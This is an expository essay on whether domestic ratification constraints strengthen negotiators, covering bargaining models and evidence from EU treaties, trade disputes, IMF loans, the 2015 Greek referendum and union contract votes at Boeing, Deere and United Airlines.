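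*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) collects several cases of what Putnam called involuntary defection. In 2003 the Turkish government agreed to let the United States send 62,000 troops through southeastern Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. On 1 March the Turkish parliament rejected the agreement. Turkey had already prepared its ports, and ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting in the eastern Mediterranean. The objections included the number of troops, the small compensation for expected economic losses and the lack of guarantees about the future of the Iraqi Kurds. In 1986 the Danish prime minister, Poul Schlüter, was similarly surprised when his parliament rejected the Single European Act, and he had to call a referendum to save his minority government.

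Kibris also includes the Versailles Treaty, because President Wilson believed that the Senate would not dare to reject it. It is a less clear example, because misjudging the senators wasn't the only cause of the failure. Wilson had also refused to accept reservations that might have saved the treaty.

These are memorable failures, so they can't show how often leaders get it wrong. Better evidence comes from Peter Evans, who edited *Double-Edged Diplomacy* with Harold Jacobson and Putnam. In a passage that Kibris quotes, Evans reports that heads of government in the book's case studies often misjudged what they could get ratified. He found no evidence that negotiators estimated their own domestic politics substantially more accurately than the other side's. If he is right, Putnam's assumption that negotiators know more about their own side is doubtful, and the danger Iida describes is common.

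In a model studied by Kibris, asking the legislators beforehand what they would approve doesn't solve the problem. Two executives bargain over a policy, and one of them needs the votes of a group of legislators whose preferences she doesn't know. The legislators can tell her, but only in public, so the foreign executive hears them too. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because the legislators can say anything without penalty and nobody can check whether it is true.

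Suppose some legislators would approve 50 and others would hold out for 60. If they expect the executive to obtain whatever they say they need, both kinds will say 60, and she learns nothing from asking. In an earlier model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a speaker with private information reveals only a range that contains it, and in one by Steven Matthews, a ratifier can convey very little about what it would veto. Kibris shows that, under certain assumptions, the ratifier can convey no information at all.

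A legislative vote can mislead negotiators, even though it should be better evidence than a speech. In February 2003 the Turkish parliament voted to let American advance guards modernise Turkish ports and airports. According to the head of the Turkish negotiating team, this vote created false expectations on both sides. Members who would accept the preparations were not necessarily willing to accept the troops.

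Kibris's model also predicts that a legislature more hawkish than its executive will want her to be averse to risk if she doesn't know its preferences. The more hawkish it is, the more cautious it wants her to be. If she knew its preferences, it would want someone bolder, because a negotiator who dislikes risk normally does worse by giving up more to avoid a breakdown. A plausible reason for preferring caution when she doesn't know them is that a cautious executive worries about being turned down at home as well as abroad, so she will hold out for a deal that is more likely to pass.

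Iida returned to uncertainty about ratifiers in a 1996 model. As Humphreys describes it, two countries divide a dollar, and each domestic voter has a minimum share they will accept for their country, so the median voter's minimum determines whether a deal is ratified. A leader who doesn't know that minimum risks a rejection. Voters in the model can communicate with the leader, but Kibris notes that they can't misrepresent what they want.

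Voters in this model also mostly vote sincerely, meaning they approve any deal that meets their minimum. In one example, Iida lets a voter refuse an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Humphreys calls this treatment informative but partial, because only one voter does this, and in only one round.

The behaviour is easy to imagine on a larger scale. Union members who would settle for a 5 percent raise may vote it down if they expect their officials to go back and get 6. A poll before the talks would give them the same reason to overstate their demands. The members gain if the employer can afford 6, but if it can't, people who would have accepted 5 may end up on strike, and their officials will have trouble telling whether the vote was sincere.

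### When both sides need approval

The other side often has a ratifier too. Tarar notes in his 2001 paper on two-sided constraints that earlier models generally allowed only one side to be constrained. He finds that a version of the Schelling conjecture still holds when both sides' constraints are known. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the other side does worse.

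The alternating-offers game from the previous section gives a rough picture of how two constraints interact. The numbers are illustrative and don't correspond to Tarar's categories. Both negotiators again have a patience of 0.9, so with no ratifiers the first side gets about 53 out of 100 when it makes the offer and 47 when the counterparty does. If the first side has a ratifier who refuses anything under 60, the counterparty has to offer 60. When the first side makes the offer, it can ask for 64, because the counterparty would otherwise wait a round to keep 40, which is worth only 36 now.

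| Least the counterparty's ratifier accepts | First side's share when the counterparty offers | First side's share when it makes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| (no ratifier) | 60 | 64 |
| 30 | 60 | 64 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 45 | no deal | no deal |

If the counterparty's ratifier would accept 30, she makes no difference, because the counterparty was already getting at least 36. If she insists on 40, the counterparty wins back 4 units when the first side makes the offer. If she insists on 45, no agreement is possible. The counterparty therefore does best with a ratifier who demands slightly less than would rule out agreement, and it can choose her well only if it knows the other side's limit.

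In Sethi and Yoo's model, both groups vote on the deal. The surplus is fixed, so they can't both gain by raising their thresholds together, but each may still prefer a high threshold to being the only side with a low one.

Tarar's results are much less favourable to the conjecture when the two sides don't know each other's constraints. In one equilibrium, the complete opposite of what the conjecture predicts occurs, as a delay in reaching agreement leaves both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this result shows that sensible bargainers could end up in such a delay, not that they usually do. Tarar also finds that part of the advantage sometimes remains under incomplete information.

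A simple example shows how delay could do this. Suppose the constrained side can convince the counterparty that its ratifier requires 60 of the 100 units only by refusing offers for a while, and each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by a tenth. After one round, the constrained side's 60 is worth 54, still more than the 50 it would get from an immediate even split. After two rounds, its 60 is worth 48.6 and the counterparty's 40 is worth 32.4, so both sides would have done better with no veto and an even split on the first day.

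### Promises made in public

Leaders can constrain themselves without a legislature by promising voters a particular result before the talks begin, so that coming home with less would be embarrassing. Schelling describes national representatives whose public statements turn opinion at home against any concession. If they can arrange for critics to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, the other side can see that they would have trouble conceding anything.

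Such a promise differs from a ratifier's veto because the leader can still break it by signing the deal and accepting the political damage. How much the promise helps her depends on how bad that damage would be and whether the counterparty can see that.

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled these promises in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). They found that a public commitment gives a leader leverage if breaking it would be politically damaging at home. But if both leaders would suffer fairly similar damage, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each leader's best choice is to make a high demand, but the two demands can't both be met, and both leaders would do better if neither could make such demands.

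Suppose, for instance, that each of two leaders decides whether to promise her voters 60 of the 100 units. A leader who promises loses half a unit of political standing for every unit she falls short. If neither promises, they split evenly and each gets 50. If only one does, assume that she gets her 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they still have to split evenly, so each falls 10 short and ends up with a net 45. Each leader does better by promising, whatever the other does, because she gets 60 instead of 50 if the other doesn't promise and 45 instead of 40 if the other does. So both promise, and each ends up with 5 less than if neither had.

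Leventoğlu and Tarar point out that this gives both sides a reason to negotiate in secret. Schelling had similarly observed that a side with no public of its own may try to exclude the other side's public, and that two sides that both fear a stalemate may try to enforce secrecy. Secrecy gives them flexibility, but they may lose that advantage later if people who heard nothing of the talks still have to ratify the result.

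*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives a more hopeful account. In the model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, either side can back down and accept what the other's demand leaves, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. If neither backs down, they wait a round and announce new demands.

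A bargainer can therefore weaken the other side's commitment by asking for less. Suppose two sides are dividing 100. The first has demanded 60 and incurs a penalty of 2 for each unit it concedes, and waiting for the next round is worth 40 to it. If the second side demands 50, backing down would give the first side 50 minus a penalty of 20, or 30, so it stands firm and the talks deadlock. If the second side demands only 45, backing down gives the first side 55 minus 10, or 45, so it gives in.

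Dutta finds that neither side backs down in equilibrium. Either the two demands fit together exactly, or both sides stick to incompatible demands and talks continue to another round. He represents bargainers who know each other well by requiring that they never follow a plan they would both want to renegotiate. Under this requirement, they agree at once, and as the loss from conceding becomes very large, the terms settle on a single division that depends on each side's patience and on how much one side loses by conceding relative to the other. Without this requirement, agreement can be delayed, and the bargainers may start with extreme demands that soften over time.

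Dutta's bargainers avoid Leventoğlu and Tarar's trap because they choose demands based on what the other side can be pushed to do, and penalties still shape the deal even though nobody incurs them. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2005 model, leaders have already made their promises when the talks start. Real politicians can often anticipate the other side's promises, but they also have to think about elections, and voters may like a demand that makes no sense in the negotiations.

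A reputation for toughness has a related drawback. In the model from *In the Shadow of Elections*, a hawkish leader has a bargaining advantage over a dove. If voters choose candidates based on what they expect each to do, this advantage can lead the hawk to reject deals that would benefit both sides in the short term. In extreme cases, the hawk agrees to worse deals than a dove would.

### How demanding the ratifier should be

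A side that could choose its own ratifier would want one who is just tough enough. The choice is easy with full information, because the ratifier should insist on everything except the counterparty's minimum, but the calculation changes if nobody knows that minimum.

Let the counterparty need a share anywhere from 0 to 60 of the 100 units, each value equally likely. This might be what it could get from another partner, or what its own ratifier insists on because the ratifier has such an alternative. Call the constrained side's threshold *t*, and assume that the two sides settle at exactly *t* if they settle at all. The counterparty is then left with 100 − *t*. For any *t* up to 40 that is at least 60, which is always enough, so the deal always goes through. Above 40, it goes through with probability (100 − *t*)/60, and the constrained side expects

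*t*(100 − *t*)/60.

The last column below gives the counterparty's average gain over what it would have had without a deal.

| Threshold *t* | Chance of failure | Constrained side's average share | Counterparty's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 1/6 | 41.7 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 2/3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |

Up to 40, a tougher ratifier benefits the constrained side with no offsetting loss. Between 40 and 50, each extra unit gains that side slightly more from the deals that survive than it loses from the ones that fail. The two effects balance at 50, and after that the losses are larger. A ratifier who insists on 60 gets the constrained side the same average as one who insists on 40, but a third of the deals fail and the counterparty's gain falls by more than half. At 80, both sides do much worse than at 40.

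The best threshold therefore gives the constrained side an average of only 1.7 units more than one that never causes a failure, with a one-in-six chance of getting nothing. That is a poor trade for a negotiator whose job depends on coming home with an agreement. The gain also disappears if the constrained side loses just 10 more units when talks fail, through wasted months or damaged relations, because a threshold of 50 then averages exactly 40, the same as the safe one.

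A good alternative has the opposite effect, because toughness is worth more to a side that can do without the deal. If the constrained side can get 20 elsewhere when the talks fail, its best threshold rises to 60, which gives it an average of 46.7.

Better information about the counterparty helps the constrained side even more. In the original example, the counterparty needs 30 on average. If the constrained side knew that the counterparty needed between 20 and 40, its best threshold would be 60 and the deal would never fail. If it knew that the counterparty needed exactly 30, it could choose a ratifier who insisted on 70 and get 70. Without that information, it would get an average of 41.7 with the best ratifier it could choose.

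## Evidence from treaties, trade talks and international loans

A clean test of the Schelling conjecture would run the same negotiation twice, once with a ratifier and once without. Governments negotiate a treaty only once, so researchers compare countries, or issues within one treaty. They also have to define "constraint" and "success". Both are hard to measure, and a definition that looks reasonable can produce the expected result almost by itself.

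### The Amsterdam Treaty

Several studies use the 1996–97 conference where the fifteen members of the European Union negotiated the Treaty of Amsterdam. Every government could block the treaty during the negotiations, and every country then had to ratify it, which was much harder in some countries than in others. Portugal needed a simple majority in one chamber, while Denmark needed five-sixths of its parliament and had to hold a referendum if the vote fell short.

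In *In View of Ratification*, Hug and Koenig examined 79 issues from this conference. Preparatory meetings had produced a very ambitious draft, and the governments removed about half of the issues before everybody could accept the rest. A task force of the European Parliament had recorded each government's position on each issue. Hug and Koenig measured domestic constraints with an opinion survey from the spring of 1997. They treated the share of a party's supporters who favoured European action in an area as the party's position, and identified the party whose votes decided ratification under each country's rules. If fewer than half of that party's supporters were in favour, they counted the government as constrained in that area. They measured each government's success by comparing its stated positions with the final treaty and with the arrangements the treaty replaced.

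Hug and Koenig's model implies that the same parliament can help one government and hurt another. Suppose a draft covers two issues, X and Y, and parliament would reject the pair but approve X alone. A government that wanted only X can insist on removing Y and get exactly what it wanted, while one that wanted both must also ask for Y to be removed and gets less than it hoped for. Hug and Koenig therefore expected a country to gain most when its government and its decisive party both preferred the status quo.

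Koenig and Slapin report that removing issues left every country better off than under the old arrangements, and that countries with constraints in more areas gained more. This supports the conjecture, but a government that wants no change can also block change by itself when the treaty needs unanimity, so it is hard to know how much its parliament added to its leverage.

Koenig and Slapin's own study, *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, adds issues about EU institutions and procedures, bringing the total to more than 200. They built several bargaining games and checked which one's predictions came closest to the actual treaty. In some of these games, a country's patience is the fraction of possible constraints it faced. Finland had constraints in five of six policy areas, so its patience is 5/6, while the European Parliament has no ratifier and therefore a patience of zero. When the two bargain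 over 100 units, Finland gets 83 even though the Parliament makes the first offer.

These games thus assume that being constrained is an advantage. The test is whether that assumption improves predictions. The table shows the distance between each predicted outcome and the real treaty, so smaller numbers are better. Finland was the most constrained country on policy, and Denmark was the most constrained on institutions.

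| Game | Policy issues | Institutional issues |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Dutch presidency makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| European Parliament bargains with the most constrained country | 0.70 | 2.07 |
| Dutch presidency bargains with the most constrained country | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| European Parliament bargains with Britain | 0.76 | 4.15 |
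| Dutch presidency bargains with Britain | 1.18 | 2.18 |

On policy, the games with Finland come close to the treaty, partly because the treaty happened to fall near the line between Finland's position and the European Parliament's. On institutions, the two take-it-or-leave-it games, which leave out national parliaments, come slightly closer to the treaty than the best game with Denmark. The counts of constraints are also inconsistent. The paper lists one policy constraint for Britain and two for the Netherlands, but its calculations use four and one. For these reasons, the distances are weak evidence.

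Koenig and Slapin also looked at divided governments, meaning those whose own parties favoured integration in some area while the decisive party in parliament did not. They expected division to help a government that was less keen on integration than the others were on average, but not a very keen one. Austria and Denmark were in the favourable position on policy, and the treaty ended up between the two. Denmark and Finland were in it on institutions, and both did well. France, Italy and the Netherlands had keen governments and reluctant parliaments, and the treaty ended up further from what they wanted. Sweden was in the same position but did fairly well. The pattern fits Milner and Rosendorff's warning about legislatures that are too hawkish, though it depends on a handful of countries.

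Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted on both kinds of issue. Its five-sixths rule may have helped, and the other governments knew that Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. But Denmark also wanted fairly little change, which is easy to get when every government has a veto.

Slapin (2008), in *Bargaining Power at Europe's Intergovernmental Conferences*, tested whether a country's influence over the Amsterdam Treaty came from its size and resources or from its ability to veto the treaty. He found strong evidence for the veto. In his book *Veto Power* (Slapin 2011), he reports that small countries sceptical of integration, especially the Nordic ones, got their way most often. He also finds "some support" for the idea that constraints at home strengthened a government's position, a weaker claim than he makes for the veto.

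Slapin acknowledges that one treaty may not be typical, so he also followed disputes over voting weights in the Council of Ministers and the number of European commissioners through later conferences. The large countries had to give way to small ones at Amsterdam and again at Nice. He argues that a veto gives a country this leverage only if the other members can't credibly threaten to exclude it for using the veto.

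Another problem is that these studies measure success against governments' stated positions, so a parliament that only lowers what its government asks for can appear to give it bargaining power. Koenig and Slapin accept that governments may have considered their parliaments before stating a position. Suppose a government privately wants 80 on some scale, knows that its parliament will accept only 50, and asks for 50. If the treaty gives it 50, it appears to have won completely, although it got 30 less than it wanted.

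### Ordinary EU laws

Belgium and France delayed an EU law on chocolate for many years because their manufacturers did not want competition from British chocolate made with vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. The final law allowed several of these fats and let Britain and Ireland keep selling their own milk chocolate, even though the Belgian and French governments had looked like good examples of Schelling's constrained bargainer.

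*Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006) uses this case to introduce a broader test of whether domestic constraints help predict EU decisions. It adds those constraints to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model that selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains, and compares the predictions with actual decisions. The test measures how accurate the predictions are, not whether a particular country gained. Versions that measured constraints by ideology alone, or by whether negotiators made threats, predicted outcomes rather badly. The version that combined ideology with domestic institutions did best of those with constraints, but adding constraints didn't improve much on the standard model.

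Their chapter is part of a large project on 66 European Commission proposals. Schneider, Finke and Bailer also analysed 66 EU decisions in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010) and found that domestic constraints mattered little.

One reason for the contrast with Amsterdam is that national parliaments do not ratify ordinary EU laws. The Council of Ministers and the European Parliament adopt them, and the Council often votes by qualified majority, so it can overrule a few of its members. A minister may face pressure at home, but no domestic ratifier can stop the law. These studies therefore test a looser idea than Putnam's.

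*Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006) suggests another reason. It finds that EU governments prefer to decide by consensus even when a majority would be enough. Governments meet constantly and their alliances shift from one issue to the next, so a country that gives way today can expect help later on issues it cares about more. Regular threats that a parliament will reject a proposal would damage this arrangement, and other governments would presumably soon ignore them.

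The most accurate model in the project averages all positions, weighted by each participant's power and by how much it cares about the issue. If a country has a tenth of the total weight and pressure at home moves its position from 60 to 40, the predicted outcome moves by only 2 points. If the same country were negotiating a treaty that needed unanimous ratification, and its parliament would accept nothing above 40, the outcome could not be higher than 40. Pressure at home may still affect ordinary laws by making a government care more, which raises its weight, but a test that treats pressure and how much the government cares as separate factors could miss this.

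Johansson, in *Behavioural Effects of Domestic Constraints in EU Council Negotiations*, summarises the research in much the same way, with some support for the conjecture in grand bargains and none in legislation. He also points out that researchers measure the constraint and the outcome but seldom check whether negotiators mentioned the constraint or whether anyone believed them. Without that check, a constrained country's good result could have several other causes.

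### Trade disputes and a reopened farm deal

Section 301 of US trade law lets the government threaten to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The resulting disputes allow a comparison between very different counterparties. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) reports Duchesne's earlier analysis of these disputes between 1975 and 1993. He measured how heavily domestic institutions bound the foreign government and how far the American negotiators got what they wanted. With the other variables held at their averages, American success fell rapidly as domestic constraints on the foreign government increased. The paper gives no figure for the decline.

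They contrast the EU, where many member governments might block a deal, with Japan, where a government with a parliamentary majority faces no institutional veto. The United States did much better against Japan. But the EU also had less to lose from a trade war. Relative to the size of their economies, the EU and the United States depended about equally on their trade with each other, whereas Japan depended on exports to the United States about four times as much as the United States depended on exports to Japan. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show whether the Europeans did well because of their institutions or because they had less to lose.

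The same article describes a case closer to the ideal test, in which two sides negotiated a deal and then renegotiated it after one side's veto had become stronger. In 1987, during the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, the United States proposed ending all farm subsidies by 2000. The European governments, with France the most reluctant, could agree only on much smaller changes. Attempts to conclude the talks failed in 1990 and 1991.

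The EU reformed its farm policy in 1992, which gave the European Commission more freedom when negotiating trade deals for the member countries. That November, the Commission reached an agreement with the Americans at Blair House in Washington that would, among other things, cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent and spending on export subsidies by 36 percent.

France objected at once. French farmers protested violently, and the agreement became a central issue in the parliamentary election of March 1993. That September, the EU governments asked for a "clarification" of Blair House, took closer control of the Commission and informally decided to approve the final result of the round by consensus, which gave France its veto back. The Americans eventually reopened the agreement and weakened it, which particularly benefited French farmers.

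The parties and the subject were the same both times, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons between countries. But the American negotiators' own authority from Congress was due to expire on 15 December 1993, so they had much more to lose from delay that autumn than a year earlier. The stronger veto and the approaching deadline both favoured the Europeans, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

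France got a better deal, but other EU governments had been willing to accept the first one. The French demands also put the whole trade round at risk. The same need for unanimity had already helped block an agreement for years.

In Clark and colleagues' view, both sides used the tactic, since the Americans also warned that Congress might retaliate if the Europeans conceded too little. But Peter Evans concluded from the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands, and usually failed when they did. Most of the leverage in these cases came from opposition that the negotiators already faced.

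### Loans from the IMF

Loans from the International Monetary Fund are a hard case for the conjecture because the borrowing government usually needs the money soon. Often the loan doesn't require a formal vote either, though strikes or an election defeat can amount to a failed ratification in Putnam's sense.

Caraway, Rickard and Anner (2012), in *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics*, studied the labour conditions in IMF loans from 1980 to 2000, such as requirements to cut public-sector jobs. They measured constraint by the strength of organised labour and success by how intrusive the conditions were. Democracies with stronger labour movements received less intrusive conditions.

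Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections*, found that governments that negotiated a loan within six months before a democratic election got less stringent labour conditions. The conditions were stricter when the next election was further away.

The second result is harder to attribute to other differences between countries, because an approaching election changes the pressure on a government without changing much else about the country, whereas countries with strong unions differ from those with weak ones in many respects. But governments can sometimes choose when to borrow, and those that could wait until after the election may have done so. The Fund may also have asked for less on labour and more on something else, such as taxes, in which case looking only at labour conditions would make a trade look like a concession.

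### Greece in July 2015

The Greek government tried to use a popular vote to strengthen its bargaining position, broadly in line with the conjecture. In the summer of 2015 it was running out of money, the country's banks had closed, and it disliked the terms on which its European creditors and the IMF would extend their loans. It put those terms to a referendum on 5 July and campaigned for a No, which 61 percent of voters chose.

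The government had asked for a No in order to get less austerity, but it ended up with more. On 13 July it accepted the outline of a new loan programme that required immediate changes to taxes and pensions and a fund to sell or manage €50 billion of state assets. The programme also offered up to €86 billion over three years, far more than the proposal that voters had rejected, so the two packages are not directly comparable.

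Frieden and Walter (2018), in *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond*, explain this by what would have happened without a deal. Many Greeks opposed the creditors' terms but opposed leaving the euro even more. Suppose a Greek voter values a better deal at 60, the creditors' terms at 30 and leaving the euro at 0. She would vote No in the hope of getting the better deal, but if the creditors refused to move, she would want her government to accept their terms. Greeks voted only on the creditors' proposal, not on whether they would rather leave the euro than accept it, so the creditors had little reason to treat the result as a veto.

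Frieden and Walter conclude that the referendum weakened Greece further by exposing a bluff. But the No vote alone couldn't have exposed it, because the vote was consistent with Greece being ready to leave the euro. The creditors learned that Greece wasn't ready when the government had to choose between leaving and accepting their terms.

Danish voters had gained much more than the Greeks by voting no in 1992. After they rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the other governments offered Denmark exemptions from parts of it, and the Danes approved the treaty in a second vote. The other governments could not bring the new treaty into effect without Denmark. While Denmark waited, the existing treaties remained in force and its banks stayed open. Greek voters could refuse just as clearly, but without a deal they faced a financial collapse that had already begun.

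The creditors needed approval at home too. The German parliament had to vote first on opening negotiations for the new programme and then on the programme itself, and dozens of members of Chancellor Merkel's own bloc voted against her both times. Their refusal was easier to believe, since a German legislator could prefer a Greek exit to another large loan. Frieden and Walter also think Germany probably gained some leverage from the Alternative for Germany, which campaigned for the country to leave the euro. The party had no seats in the federal parliament in 2015, so it could threaten to take votes from the government but couldn't block a loan.

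Wider research on the euro crisis supports this. Frieden and Walter summarise several studies of 47 proposals for reforming the currency union. In one, governments under less pressure from financial markets had more bargaining power. In another, EU countries outside the euro had more bargaining power than those inside it. If the Amsterdam negotiations had failed, the old treaty would have stayed in place, which suited sceptical countries quite well. Failed negotiations in the euro crisis could have broken up the currency, so a hostile public strengthened a government's position only if that public could accept a breakup.

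### Agreements that never appear in the data

Studies that compare signed agreements can overstate the benefit of a demanding ratifier, because negotiations that end without a signed treaty leave no terms to measure.

In a hypothetical example, ten negotiations without a ratifier all end in an even split of 100 units. In another ten, one side has a ratifier who insists on 60, and four of these negotiations fail because the counterparty can't concede that much. A researcher who looks only at signed agreements finds that the sides with a ratifier got 60 on average, compared with 50 for each side in the negotiations without one. If the four failures count as zero, the average for the sides with a ratifier falls to 36.

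Hug and Koenig avoid part of this problem because they know which issues the governments removed from the Amsterdam draft. But before the draft was written, a 1995 summit had already taken the admission of new members and the EU's future budget off the conference's agenda. Frieden and Walter note that large-scale debt relief never reached the negotiating table in the euro crisis. They suggest this may help explain why one study they review found that Germany did not dictate the terms of reform. Germany may have used its influence earlier, when governments were deciding which options to discuss.

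Trade disputes have a different selection problem. Clark and colleagues believe that most complaints under Section 301 ended before they became formal cases, because the American complaint was weak or the other country conceded early. The formal cases would be those with an uncertain outcome, which might explain why the EU, the most evenly matched opponent, accounts for 20 of the 75. If the governments with the weakest vetoes conceded before a formal case began, the formal cases would understate how much a strong veto helps.

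An easy approval can hide a ratifier's influence, as in Humphreys's model. EU countries ratified the Amsterdam Treaty with little trouble, partly because their governments had circulated drafts widely and avoided proposals that might fail at home.

The losses are easier to see in research on whether countries sign agreements at all. Mansfield and Milner (2012), in *Votes, Vetoes, and the Political Economy of International Trade Agreements*, find that countries with more veto players, meaning people or institutions whose consent a policy needs, are less likely to form preferential trade agreements. Putnam described this disadvantage of a small win-set. If a ratifier raises a country's share from 50 to 60 percent, and a failed deal is worth nothing, the country gains on average only if fewer than one in six deals fail as a result. Studies of treaty terms and studies of treaty formation mostly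 cover different negotiations, so nobody can yet combine the two effects for the same set of countries.

The EU's proposed constitution shows how large the loss can be. Koenig, Daimer and Finke (2008) report that ten countries announced referendums on it while the governments were still negotiating. They note that referendums had been a powerful way to win concessions in earlier treaty talks, though some governments may have announced one because of pressure at home. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, and it never took effect.

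## Evidence from union votes, takeovers and laboratory bargaining

The effect of rejecting a deal is easier to study in union contracts than in treaties, because treaties seldom get a second vote. In many American unions, officials negotiate a tentative agreement with the employer and the members then vote on it. If the members reject it, the two sides usually resume negotiating, and researchers can compare the next offer with the rejected one.

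### Three votes at Boeing

In September 2024, union officials representing 33,000 Boeing machinists agreed to a contract that would have raised pay by 25 percent over four years. They recommended it to the members, according to Labor Notes' *Boeing Machinists End 53-Day Strike with 38 Percent Raise*. On 12 September, 94.6 percent of voters rejected it and 96 percent voted to strike (Fortune, 2024), and the strike began the next day.

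Boeing then offered a 30 percent raise, which the union refused to put to a vote, according to Aviation News Online's *Striking Boeing workers reject 35% wage deal* (2024). Boeing next offered 35 percent, with 12 percent taking effect immediately. The union claimed "tremendous gains" in this agreement, although it had been asking for 40 percent and the return of a traditional pension. On 23 October, 64 percent of voters rejected the agreement.

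Boeing wanted the members to vote on the same offer again, but the union refused. After another week of talks, Boeing offered a 38 percent pay increase and raised the signing bonus from $7,000 to $12,000, but it never restored the pension. The union's leaders backed this offer, according to OPB's *Boeing machinists approve contract, bringing an end to a bruising seven-week strike* (2024), and 59 percent of voters approved it on 4 November.

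The members were plainly more hawkish than their negotiators in September. If the officials could have signed the contract themselves, the machinists would presumably have got 25 percent and there would have been no strike.

The refusals paid off if the workers gained more than the wages they lost on strike. The 53 days cost them about 14.5 percent of a year's pay. If the extra 13 percentage points arrived in four equal yearly steps, a machinist would gain 3.25 percent of his old annual pay in the first year, 6.5 percent in the second, and 32.5 percent over the whole contract, more than twice what he lost. Under the same assumption, the October refusal also paid off. It added 3 points to the raise, worth about 7.5 percent of a year's pay, and $5,000 to the bonus, while the 12 extra days on strike cost about 3.3 percent.

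Estimates of what the strike cost Boeing vary widely. Labor Notes puts it at $5.5 billion. S&P Global Ratings estimated nearly $1 billion a month, according to Washington Examiner's *Boeing machinists union reject offer featuring 35% wage increase* (2024). At that rate, the whole strike cost less than $2 billion. The two estimates presumably count different things. Boeing also reported a $6.1 billion loss for the third quarter, but the strike can't have caused all of it, because the quarter ended less than three weeks after the strike began.

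Even the lower estimate comes to more than $50,000 per striking worker. For a machinist earning $75,000, the extra raise in the example above is worth about $24,000 over four years. Boeing would therefore have saved money by offering 38 percent in September, if it had known that the members would refuse 25 percent. The union's negotiators apparently didn't know either, since they had recommended the deal.

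### The second refusal at Deere

Workers at the farm-equipment maker Deere also voted three times, in the autumn of 2021. The first agreement included immediate raises of 5 percent for some of them. It would have kept new employees out of the company's pension plan (Pension Rights Center, *John Deere workers successfully resist demand for pension freeze of new hires*). More than 90 percent voted no on 10 October, and over 10,000 workers went on strike four days later.

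The next agreement dropped the pension change and roughly doubled the raises. Michigan Public (2021) lists increases of 10 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the third and fifth, lump sums of 3 percent in the other three years, and an $8,500 bonus. On 2 November, 55 percent of voters rejected this agreement too.

The John Deere workers gained very little by rejecting the second offer. The third made only modest changes to an incentive pay plan, and Associated Press' *John Deere workers approve new contract offer, will end strike* (2021) calls it "strikingly similar" to the second. This time 61 percent approved. The additional 15 days on strike had cost each worker about 4 percent of a year's pay.

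| Offer refused | Share voting no | What the next vote's offer added |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, September 2024: 25% over four years | 94.6% | 10 points on the raise |
| Boeing, October 2024: 35% over four years | 64% | 3 points, and $5,000 on the bonus |
| Deere, October 2021: 5% at once for some workers | over 90% | raises roughly doubled, pensions kept for new hires |
| Deere, November 2021: 10% at once, 5% twice later | 55% | modest changes to incentive pay |

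At both companies, the bigger the vote against an offer, the more the next one improved. One likely reason is that the employer can see from the count how many more votes it needs. When 55 percent vote no, the employer has to win over only about one in eleven of them, whereas Boeing needed almost half after its first vote. The union can't easily hide the count, because it has to announce the result.

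But the vote count doesn't measure how much money would change a voter's mind. At Deere, support rose from 45 to 61 percent while the terms hardly changed, so many workers must have switched for other reasons. Some had probably run short of money, and others may have decided that the company would not improve its offer again. In the terms of Humphreys's model, the ratifier had run out of patience, and Deere gained by waiting.

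### A refusal without a strike

At Boeing and Deere, the effect of the vote is hard to separate from the effect of the strike. The vote lets members turn down an offer, while a strike changes what each side loses until they agree. A union whose officials could sign without a member vote might still strike, and members might reject a contract but stay at work.

US airlines come close to the second case. *Labor contract negotiations in the airline industry*, by von Nordenflycht and Kochan (2003), explains the law that governs their contract talks. An airline contract has no fixed expiry date, and its terms stay in force until a new contract replaces it. The union can't strike until a federal agency, the National Mediation Board, declares an impasse and a cooling-off period has passed. The board can delay declaring an impasse indefinitely. Members who reject a deal therefore keep working at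 their old wages, which may suit the airline.

In July 2025, 71 percent of voting flight attendants at United Airlines rejected a contract with cumulative raises of up to 45.6 percent over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025). They approved another in May 2026, with 82 percent in favour. It raised pay by an average of 31 percent that summer, according to Associated Press' *United flight attendants ratify 5-year contract with 31% pay hike* (2026), and included pay for boarding time, limits on overnight flying and $741 million in back pay. The 31 percent isn't comparable with the earlier 45.6 percent, which was the most any attendant could have received over five years.

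*United Flight Attendants Are Finally Getting A Raise*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, compared the two deals before the second vote. It argues that the union had already got all the money United was willing to pay, so the second round mostly redistributed it. The attendants gained better rules on hotels and night work. In return, United won the right to own a regional airline without staffing it with union members, and the back pay for 2024 fell from 14 percent of earnings to 4 percent. An attendant who had earned $60,000 that year gave up $6,000. Boarding pay, which the rejected contract would have started in December 2025, began about six months later.

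This is one writer's assessment, and some attendants may value shorter nights more than the money. The 82 percent approval doesn't settle the question either. By then the attendants had gone almost six years without a raise and were choosing between the new deal and more waiting, so even someone who wished she had taken the 2025 offer would have had good reason to vote yes.

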